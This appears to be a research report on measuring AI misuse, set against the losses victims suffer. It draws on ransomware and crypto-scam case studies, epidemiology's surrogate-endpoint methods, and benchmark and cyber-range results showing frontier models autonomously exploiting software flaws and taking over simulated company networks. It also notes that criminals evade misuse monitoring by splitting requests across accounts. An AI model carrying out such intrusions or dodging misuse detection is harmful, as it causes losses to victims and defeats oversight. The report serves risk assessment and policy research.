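# Measuring AI misuse: how attack capability relates to the harm that victims suffer

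## From what a model can do to what victims lose

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. In cybercrime and online fraud, this can mean having a model write code that breaks into a company's network, or messages that help a swindler win a stranger's trust. The companies that build the most capable models, and the government institutes that test them, mostly judge the danger by what a model can do in tests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bases its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity on a model's capabilities, without counting victims or financial losses. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

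An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Credentials are login details such as a username and password, and a criminal who has working ones may not need an exploit. Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or machines until the victim pays. Gangs that use it often copy the data first so they can also threaten to publish it.

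### An intrusion and a scam

In October 2023 a ransomware gang called Rhysida attacked the British Library, the UK's national library. The Library later published an unusually frank account of the attack, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024). Investigators never established for certain how the gang got in, because the attackers had wrecked servers and covered their tracks. Most probably they used the login of someone with administrator rights, which they could have got through a deceptive email or by repeatedly guessing the password. The earliest intrusion that investigators found was on a server that contractors and IT staff used for remote work. That server did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. The Library had introduced multi-factor authentication for its cloud services in 2020 but had left out this part of the network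 because of practicality and cost. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, attributed the escalation of the attack to the lack of multi-factor authentication on an administrator account in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025).

An outsider was on the network by 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October and began moving around it three minutes later. At 00:21 the monitoring system automatically blocked the activity, and the security manager then extended the block. The infrastructure team checked the logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. Early on Saturday 440 gigabytes of data left the network. At 07:35 a member of the technology team could not access the network.

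The gang took about 600 gigabytes of data, just under half a million documents. The Library paid no ransom, and the gang put the data up for auction and then dumped it online. The worst damage came from the destroyed servers. The Library still had safe copies of its digital collections, but it had no working machines to restore them to, and much of its older software would not run on modern ones. A searchable catalogue came back in January 2024. In March, readers could still access only about half of the physical collection, and the Library had not finished calculating the cost of the attack. More than two years after the attack, it was still restoring services, according to *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), an account by the vendor Databarracks.

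*Ohio Brother and Sister Lose More Than $1M in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, describes a scam that began when an elderly man in Bristolville, Ohio, answered a text from a stranger looking for someone named Zach. The two became friendly and moved to the messaging app Telegram, where the stranger posed as a successful investor and encouraged him to buy cryptocurrency. When one exchange limited his purchases, the scammer had him open an account at another. He wired more than $1 million of his own money, sent the cryptocurrency to a fake investment platform, and persuaded his sister to invest more than $600,000. When he tried to withdraw some of his gains, he could not. His sister was told that she must first pay a 10 percent tax, which did not fit what he knew about taxes.

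He complained to the FBI in November 2024. Investigators traced about $200,000 of his money to a single cryptocurrency address, and on 31 December the company that issues the currency froze the roughly $325,000 held there. Prosecutors allege that the rest came from other frauds. In August 2025 they asked a court for the money so that they could return it to victims.

Most of this is common outside Ohio too. FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes the same standard progression: a wrong number, weeks of friendship, a fraudulent platform with invented profits, sometimes a small genuine withdrawal to build confidence, and invented taxes or fees at the end. The prosecutors don't mention AI. Both crimes succeeded with methods older than today's models, so they are convenient cases for examining, step by step, what a model would have changed.

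### What lies between ability and loss

How much victims lose depends on at least six factors besides what a model can do: access to the model, adoption by criminals, the number of attempts, the share that succeed, the loss from each success, and how much of that loss victims or the police recover.

Access comes first because criminals can use only the models they can get. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and sometimes limit a model's release. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Anthropic at first gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such limits delay criminals' access to new capabilities until open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's supervision. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute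 (AISI) found that they trailed the best closed models by six to ten months on cyber tasks, and it has since measured narrower gaps.

Adoption is harder to observe, and it needs to be measured separately from whether AI has replaced criminals' labor. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run investment scams like the one in Ohio. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, chiefly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Yet in one division of about 300, 87 percent of the staff still did the scripted work of finding victims and gaining their trust. Insiders explained that trafficked workers cost less than paying for a model to do it. Senior staff took over to extract the money, a step the syndicates would not leave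 to software. The interviews on AI date from late 2024 and 2025, and cheaper models may since have changed that cost comparison.

AI most obviously increases the number of attempts. FinCEN described scam outreach to millions of people, nearly all of whom presumably ignored it and appear in no statistics. A model can send more of these messages in more languages, but doubling the messages won't necessarily double the losses. The extra messages may reach people who are less likely to answer, or the few senior operators who close the deals may already have as many victims as they can handle. Their capacity would then be the bottleneck that limits how many attacks succeed.

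Whether an attempt succeeds depends heavily on the defenses it meets. At the British Library, one security program stopped the attackers' encryption from running on laptops and desktops, but older software on the servers failed to stop it. The automatic block on the first night also came close to stopping the attack. In Ohio, the first exchange's purchase limit was a defense too, but a second account was enough to get around it. The simulated networks on which AISI tests models have lacked defenders who respond.

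The loss from a successful attack varies widely. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the average loss per complaint was $20,699. The average for investment fraud alone works out to about $118,500. The size of the British Library's loss depended heavily on the age of its systems, which no test of an attacker's skill would measure.

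Finally, recovery can cancel part of a loss. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team intervened in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and helped to freeze 58 percent of the money. Intervention works best when victims notice the fraud quickly, but victims of investment scams seldom do. The FBI warned 3,780 people that year that they were caught in such a scam, and 78 percent of them had not known. Recovery can also add to a loss, as it did for the Library, which had to rebuild much of its technology.

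A better model may or may not change each of these quantities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) distinguish the hazard, which is the source of a risk, from the harm, which is the bad outcome that occurs. They call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output", and say the output should be expressed in units of likelihood and damage.

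### Capability, uplift, incident and harm

Public discussion often uses the word "threat" for several different things. Capability is what a model can do in a test, and a capability indicator is any measure of it, such as a benchmark score or the time a model takes to build an exploit. Attempted misuse is when someone tries to use a model for a harmful purpose, even if the model refuses or nobody is harmed. An incident is an attack that reaches a victim, for instance by getting into a network or getting the victim to pay. Realized harm is the loss or damage that victims have suffered, reported or not.

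Any of these can occur without the others. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for opening lines but never sends them has attempted misuse and harmed nobody. The intruder who entered the Library's network on the Wednesday night caused an incident then, but most of the harm came on the Saturday. The Ohio family lost its savings, and prosecutors have not described any misuse of AI in that case.

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do with the other tools available. For example, one trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of a fake investment platform, source code included, sold online for a little over $200. A model that can write such a platform from scratch has an impressive capability, but that capability is worth only about $200 to a syndicate that can buy a copy instead.

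Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the comparison into a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

The people without AI keep their search engines, manuals and ordinary software, since taking these away would make the model look more useful than it is. If 40 of 100 people complete a task with ordinary tools and 50 of 100 complete it when they also have a model, the success rate with AI is 50 percent, but U, the ratio of the two rates, is only 1.25. If nobody succeeds without the model and some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a harmless person dangerous. Ratios can also make small effects look large. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 5 in 1,000 is only four more successes, but it gives a U of 5, the level they offer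 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The importance of that rise depends on the total number of attempts, which the experiment cannot measure.

An attacker can't make the same first attempt both with and without a model, so researchers compare groups. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, assigned 157 people to work with or without AI and found mostly insignificant uplift for complete attacks, though they tested models from 2025. The baseline also changes once last year's models are free to download. Those models then count among the "other available tools", and a new model's uplift is only what it adds to them.

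### Early and distant, or late and close

How much can laboratories and regulators learn about what victims lose by measuring what models do, and which measures should they follow? The candidate measures have nearly opposite faults. A laboratory can measure a model's capability before release, repeat the test under identical conditions and compare the result with last month's. But the link between that result and victims' losses depends on all six quantities above.

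Harm figures measure the right thing, but they come late and are incomplete, in places badly so. The FBI published its figures for 2025 on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so a theft in January 2025 took about fifteen months to appear in the annual total. Ransomware victims reported a little over $32 million in losses across 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 each. That average seems far too low given attacks like the one on the British Library. The FBI explains that its ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and outside repair work, and that some victims report no amount at all. An American institution that refused to pay and then spent years rebuilding could therefore add almost nothing to the total.

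The gap between evidence of what models can do and evidence of what victims lose has widened fast in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder network, with no deliberately planted way in, that the institute was using by December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so a criminal using the public version would face obstacles that the testers did not. The FBI's latest annual loss figures stop at the end of December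 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

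## How epidemiology tests a stand-in measure

A trial that tests whether a drug keeps people alive can take years and thousands of patients, so medical researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They call this a surrogate endpoint. Epidemiologists, who study how often diseases occur in populations and why, have a related problem because they must estimate the size of an epidemic from the minority of cases that reach a laboratory. An AI model's score on a hacking test is a surrogate for later harm, and the FBI's total of complaints is a surveillance count, like the number of laboratory cases. Medical researchers have developed tests for both kinds of measure, partly because a surrogate once misled them badly.

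### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors later have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started a pilot study of four drugs and a placebo in 500 patients. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an online record of the research, the pilot was too small to show any effect on deaths.

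The main trial, known as CAST, tested the drugs under conditions that favored them. Its investigators recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient they compared.

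The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is 7.7 percent against 3.0 percent, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one additional death for every 22 people treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disordered heartbeats, but 33 patients on them died of one or had a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90 percent of the patients on active drugs were alive at one year, against 95 percent of those on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs and continued with the third, moricizine, in a second trial that *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992)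 describes.

In the investigators' fuller analysis, the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal complications. A doctor with a patient on flecainide would have seen a steadier heart trace and nothing obviously wrong. The harm became clear only when the investigators compared deaths in the two groups.

### What a surrogate has to prove

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. Roughly, a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate must have no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse must hold too. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of outcomes among patients who get treatment Z. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write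 Prentice's working criteria as four conditions:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): for someone who already knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had adds nothing.

The last condition is the demanding one, because it means that the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. If it holds, anyone can work out the death rate under a heart drug from the extra beats alone:

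P(death | Z) = P(death | many beats) × P(many beats | Z) + P(death | few beats) × P(few beats | Z)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 percent of people with many extra heartbeats die within a year, and 2 percent of people with few. A drug that cuts the share of patients with many extra beats from 100 percent to 20 percent should then cut deaths from 6 percent to 2.8 percent. On this arithmetic, a drug that suppresses the beats cannot raise deaths. The CAST drugs did raise them, so they must have killed patients by some route that the count of extra beats did not capture and that the investigators could not identify.

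For AI misuse, Z could be the release of a new model, S its test score and T what victims lose. The fourth condition then requires two models with equal scores to lead to equal losses. The losses will very probably differ if anyone can download one model but only selected companies can use the other. A capability score alone therefore fails as a surrogate. It might still work among models released on the same terms with similar safeguards.

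The condition is also hard to check, because a trial has to show that a difference is absent, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Statisticians tried to avoid this problem by estimating what proportion of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. Buyse and Molenberghs object that this works only when the treatment has an overwhelming effect on the true outcome, which is rare. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, still calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

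### Why correlation is not enough

Before CAST, doctors had good evidence for the third condition, that extra beats predict death. People easily mistake such evidence for proof that a surrogate is valid, a mistake Fleming and DeMets criticized in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). A surrogate has to predict the *treatment's effect* on the outcome, which is much harder than predicting the outcome. Hormone therapy after menopause is another example. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, yet a randomized trial found that the therapy increased cardiac events.

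Changing a measure that correlates with an outcome may not change the outcome as expected, for several reasons. The measure may be a by-product of the actual cause. Smokers with stained fingers get more lung cancer than non-smokers, but scrubbing off the stains does not prevent the cancer. Heavy AI use by successful gangs could be a similar by-product if the most skilled criminals simply adopt new tools first. The measure may also matter for only one of several routes to the outcome. A model that writes better exploits does not help a gang that logs in with stolen passwords. Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome in some other way, as the heart drugs did. With AI, this other effect could even be beneficial, because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for the people who fix them. A release that raises test scores might therefore reduce losses.

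Some surrogates do lead to the right conclusion about a treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs analyze a trial of the drug interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The outcome was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. At six months, 54 percent of patients on interferon had lost at least two lines, against 37 percent on placebo. At a year, 54 percent on interferon had lost at least three lines, against 38 percent on placebo. The six-month result would have correctly shown that the drug did harm.

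Yet the six-month result was wrong about 35 of the 190 patients. Eighteen looked fine at six months but went on to lose three lines, and 17 looked bad but did not. So a measure can compare groups well and still predict individual cases poorly. This matters for AI misuse because a regulator who follows national losses only needs a measure that compares groups well, while a company deciding whether to ban a particular account needs one that predicts individual cases.

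One trial cannot show that the agreement will survive a change of drug. Buyse and Molenberghs stress that, short of a perfect match, a surrogate is valid only for a specific treatment. So statisticians collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and treat each trial as one point on a graph:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

Suppose each trial is plotted as a point, with its effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in the next trial to forecast the effect on the outcome. They can't if the points scatter, even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated among patients within each trial. For AI, each point would be a model release, plotted by the change in test score and the change in harm. A high-scoring model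 followed by a year of high fraud gives only one point, and a doubtful one, because other things changed that year too.

### Deciding what counts as a case

All this assumes that somebody can measure the outcome. Deaths are easy to recognize, but most other harms need a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether an event counts. Before 1990, American health departments often applied different rules to similar illnesses, which made their figures hard to compare. *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance* (1997), from the US government's public health agency, the CDC, sets common rules.

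Many of these rules grade cases by certainty. In foodborne botulism, a *probable* case has the right symptoms and a plausible source, such as home-canned food eaten in the previous 48 hours. A *confirmed* case has the symptoms and either a positive laboratory test or a shared meal with someone who tested positive. Some definitions add a *suspected* grade for weaker evidence. CDC warns officials not to use these grades to decide when to act, because they should start containing a disease as soon as they spot a problem, even if they can't classify the cases yet.

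A comparable rule for AI-assisted fraud might call a case confirmed if an AI company's records tie an account to the messages that the victim received. The case would be probable if police find scam prompts on a suspect's computer but cannot match them to the victim, and suspected if the victim merely thought that the caller's voice sounded synthetic. Adding the three grades together would give a large but nearly meaningless total. Even a confirmed case would show only that the fraudster used AI. It would not establish the attributable fraction, which is the share of harm that would not have happened without AI.

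Changing the definition of a disease can make it appear to have become more common. From 2022, US states with a lot of Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry, could count a case on laboratory evidence alone, without getting details of symptoms from doctors. In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (2024), Kugeler, Earley and colleagues found that national reports rose 68.5 percent, from an average of 37,118 a year in 2017–2019 to 62,551 in 2022. Reports in Massachusetts rose from 144 to 5,052. The researchers attribute the national rise mostly to the new counting method and advise against detailed comparison with the old figures.

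A new test can hide a real trend as well as create a false one. Laboratories used to diagnose *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, by growing the bacteria in cultures, but they have been switching to faster tests that detect the bacteria's genetic material or proteins. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall rate of diagnosed infections was stable from 2004 to 2024. Infections diagnosed by culture fell from 15.7 per 100,000 people a year in 2006–2014 to 9.9 in 2015–2023, while those diagnosed by the newer tests rose from almost none to 6.2. The newer tests detect more mild illness, so serious infections may have fallen even though the total did not. Software that detects more minor break-ins could similarly hide a fall in serious cyberattacks.

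### The surveillance pyramid

Epidemiologists picture the undercount as a pyramid, with all illnesses at the base and reported ones at the tip. For a case of food poisoning to be counted, the patient has to see a doctor and provide a sample, the laboratory has to test for the right germ and find it, and someone has to report the result. Multiplying the shares that pass each step gives the share of illnesses counted. If one sick person in five sees a doctor, one in four of those gives a sample, and the laboratory identifies the germ in four samples out of five, the system counts 4 percent of illnesses, or one in 25, even with perfect reporting.

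Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated the real multipliers, partly from a survey that asked people with diarrhea whether they had sought care and given a sample. The multiplier for *Salmonella* is about 39, so some 56,000 laboratory-confirmed infections a year imply 2.2 million infections in total. The researchers attribute 1.28 million of these to food eaten in the United States, with a 90 percent range from 866,000 to 1.76 million.

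The multiplier varies greatly with severity. It is 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, which most people recover from at home, and 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, which usually puts them in hospital. In confirmed cases *Campylobacter* looks about 90 times as common as *Listeria*, but after correction it is nearly 3,000 times as common. Cybercrime statistics are probably skewed in a similar way, though not always toward the worst cases, because a company may have strong reasons to keep quiet about a ransom. Most of the investment-scam victims whom the FBI warned in 2025 did not know they were victims, so they had not taken even the first step toward being counted. Counting AI-enabled crime requires one more step than the FBI's total does, because somebody also has to notice that AI was used.

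Health officials can find and prevent more cases of a disease if they ask for reports instead of waiting for them. In Kentucky in 1983, officials who did this for hepatitis A found nine cases they would otherwise have missed, at a cost of about $4,300. They treated the patients' contacts in time to prevent an estimated seven more cases.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and other attributes

The Kentucky figures appear in the guidelines that CDC uses to judge surveillance systems. German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001), define sensitivity as the share of true cases that a system detects, and predictive value positive as the share of reported cases that are true. Take an invented month with 1,000 fraud complaints, 100 of which involved a cloned voice, and a program that tries to flag those 100:

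| | Cloned voice | No cloned voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The program detected 60 of the 100 true cases, so its sensitivity is 60 percent. Of the 120 cases it reported, 60 were real, so its predictive value is 50 percent. Its total of 120 is fairly close to the true 100 only because the 40 cases it missed partly offset its 60 false alarms.

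If only 10 of the 1,000 complaints involved a cloned voice and the program were as accurate as before, it would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 66 of the other 990. Its predictive value would drop to 8 percent. A detector that works tolerably well on a common crime can be nearly useless on a rare one, and most new forms of AI misuse are rare at first.

German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity, one that misses most cases, can still follow the trend if it misses about the same share every year. If that share changes, the trend can mislead. For example, if victims suspect AI more often because they have read about it, reports of AI fraud can double while the fraud stays level. German and colleagues list heightened awareness among the false signals that investigators should look for before they conclude that an outbreak is real.

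Another criterion in the guidelines is representativeness, meaning that a system's cases resemble all cases in time, place and type of person. An AI company's misuse records fall short because they cover only criminals who use that company's models. How timely the data must be depends on what people could do with it. In one system for tracking *Shigella*, a gut infection, the typical case reached health officials 11 days after symptoms began, by which time the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more. Counts for recent periods need particular care because some cases have not surfaced yet. Stability means that the system keeps running and delivers data when people need it, so a misuse report that a company can quietly discontinue scores poorly.

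These goals conflict. A looser case definition raises sensitivity but usually lowers predictive value, and checking each case takes time. A health department has to decide how it will use the number before it can say whether it would rather miss cases, count false ones, or get the number later.

### Leading indicators

A leading indicator changes before the outcome does. German and colleagues observe that for harms with a long delay, early data on exposure can be more useful than timely counts of illness. For example, officials follow up on children with high blood lead levels before symptoms appear.

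Wastewater monitoring applies the same idea to infections. People with COVID-19 shed genetic material from the virus in their stool, whether or not they ever take a test. Laboratories measure its concentration at a sewage plant and adjust for the flow of water and the number of people whom the plant serves. The result has no obvious meaning in hospital beds, so analysts calibrate it against later admissions. In the simplest version,

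H(t + L) ≈ k × W(t)

where W is the wastewater level in week t, H is the number of admissions L weeks later, and k converts one into the other. Analysts choose L and k to fit past waves, then check the forecast against a wave that they left out.

The calibration doesn't last. Vaccination lowers k, because fewer infections end in hospital, and a new variant may change how much virus people shed. The choice of target also matters. When people switched to testing themselves at home, official case counts dropped relative to infections, and an indicator calibrated on those counts would have seemed to read too high. Setting an alarm threshold again means trading sensitivity against predictive value, because a lower threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms. In its framework for evaluating early outbreak detection, CDC cautioned that nobody had yet shown that such systems were useful,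 and that chasing false alarms can be expensive.

A capability score is a natural candidate for a leading indicator of AI misuse, but it is harder to calibrate than pathogen levels in sewage. Epidemics rise and fall, so each wave tests the sewage-based forecast again. The best score on a given hacking test almost always rises, so any loss figure that also grows from year to year will appear to follow it, even if the two are unrelated. Better tests would come from sudden changes, such as a jump in what models can do, a new restriction on access, or the free release of a previously closed model.

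### Where the medical analogy fails

Attackers respond to measurement as well as defense. Microbes evolve resistance to drugs, but they don't avoid towns where the health department samples sewage. A criminal who loses an account for asking a chatbot to write a scam can split the request into innocent-looking pieces, spread them over several accounts, or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The company's count of misuse then falls while the misuse continues. A surveillance system that misses many cases can still track trends if the share it misses stays constant, but here that share grows because the company was catching some cases.

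AI also varies more than a drug does. "Access to AI" can mean a novice using a free chatbot or an expert directing a team of agents with a large computing budget, and developers replace the models every few months. By the time researchers had enough data to validate a test score against losses, criminals would be using different systems. Flecainide is the same molecule today as it was in 1989, yet doctors still argue about how far the CAST result extends. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) contends that doctors have wrongly applied the result to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

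Cases of AI misuse are also hard to confirm. A laboratory can detect the toxin that causes botulism, but a phishing email written by a model may be indistinguishable from one written by a person. Confirmation usually has to come from the AI company's logs or the criminal's computer, and victims have access to neither. Cases also vary in severity far more than deaths do. One ransomware attack can cost more than thousands of small frauds combined, so losses can be disastrous even in a year when the number of cases holds steady.

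CAST could settle its question because the investigators randomly chose which patients got the drug. Researchers can assign volunteers to attack simulated targets with or without an AI model, although they cannot do the same with criminals and real victims. Such experiments have a comparison group, but they measure a surrogate instead of victims' losses.

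## Controlled tests of AI attack ability and of the help it gives people

In most tests of AI attack ability, an evaluator gives a model a target and a goal, leaves it to work, and checks whether it succeeded. These tests have no human participants and no comparison group. Anyone with access can easily repeat them on each new model, so results are plentiful. Trials that compare people with and without AI are slower and rarer, as are experiments that send AI-written scams to volunteers.

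### From puzzles to working exploits

The oldest of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

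A success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of about fifteen benchmarks, lists some that score a single attempt and others that count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in 8, 12 or 16. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

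A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10 percent if allowed one attempt and 72 percent if allowed twelve. Either figure could be the right one, depending on the attacker. Someone who attacks a copy of a program on their own machine can fail repeatedly without consequence, but someone who attacks a company's live network may get only one try before an alarm goes off.

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them and reports how models from Anthropic, where the researchers work, performed. One of the three, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It awards points for 16 abilities that an attacker could gain from a flaw, the highest of which is running any code. Mythos Preview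 reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it in the standard setup, though one did on 2 flaws with proprietary supporting software.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws, a two-hour limit for each and the usual security protections turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17 percent, compared with 15 cases for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's creators think that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited in this way at all, so Epoch AI rescales the 17 percent to about 27 percent. Mythos Preview captured the flag in another 69 cases through a different flaw. The benchmark leaves these out because it measures a specific skill, though an attacker would presumably count them as successes.

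The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, comes closest to measuring harm because its scores are in dollars. Its targets are smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and the updated version uses 12 that thieves robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview robbed all 12 in simulation when given eight tries at each, for a total of $35 million, which was $15 million more than the next model. But thieves had already found these flaws, with or without AI, so the total does not measure how much the model would add to real losses. It also depends heavily on whether a model cracks the one or two richest contracts.

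These scores went out of date within months. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The same model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. The newer flaws may be harder, or models may do better on old flaws because their training data described them. The perfect score doesn't show which explanation is right, and a better model could not score higher on the original test.

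### Simulated company networks

An attack on a company takes many steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. The easier ranges contain a planted route to the goal. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route.

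| Results reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
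| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from AISI and from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With only ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 7 to 65 percent for three successes and 26 to 88 percent for six, so the apparent improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement. AISI also measures the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

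The December result doesn't need this caution, because twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 73 percent, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. The evaluators gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

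They did this cheaply. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. Many headlines gave the time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run, which were 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. At any of these prices, computing costs would hardly limit a gang that hopes for a ransom of even a few thousand dollars. The gang would still have to pay for the rest of the operation, such as finding a victim worth attacking, negotiating and laundering the money.

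Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real network with the same defenses. Automated security software was running, but no security team monitored or responded to the alerts. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal systems without first having to break through to them. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network, so the result is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

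Other conditions may have made it harder. The network had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines. Zorz notes that it also had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. It had no staff who, like the British Library's, might extend an automatic block or lift it too soon. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as a floor for what the models can do. That seems right, but the result could overestimate or underestimate how often attacks on real companies would succeed.

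### Refusals, supporting software and staying hidden

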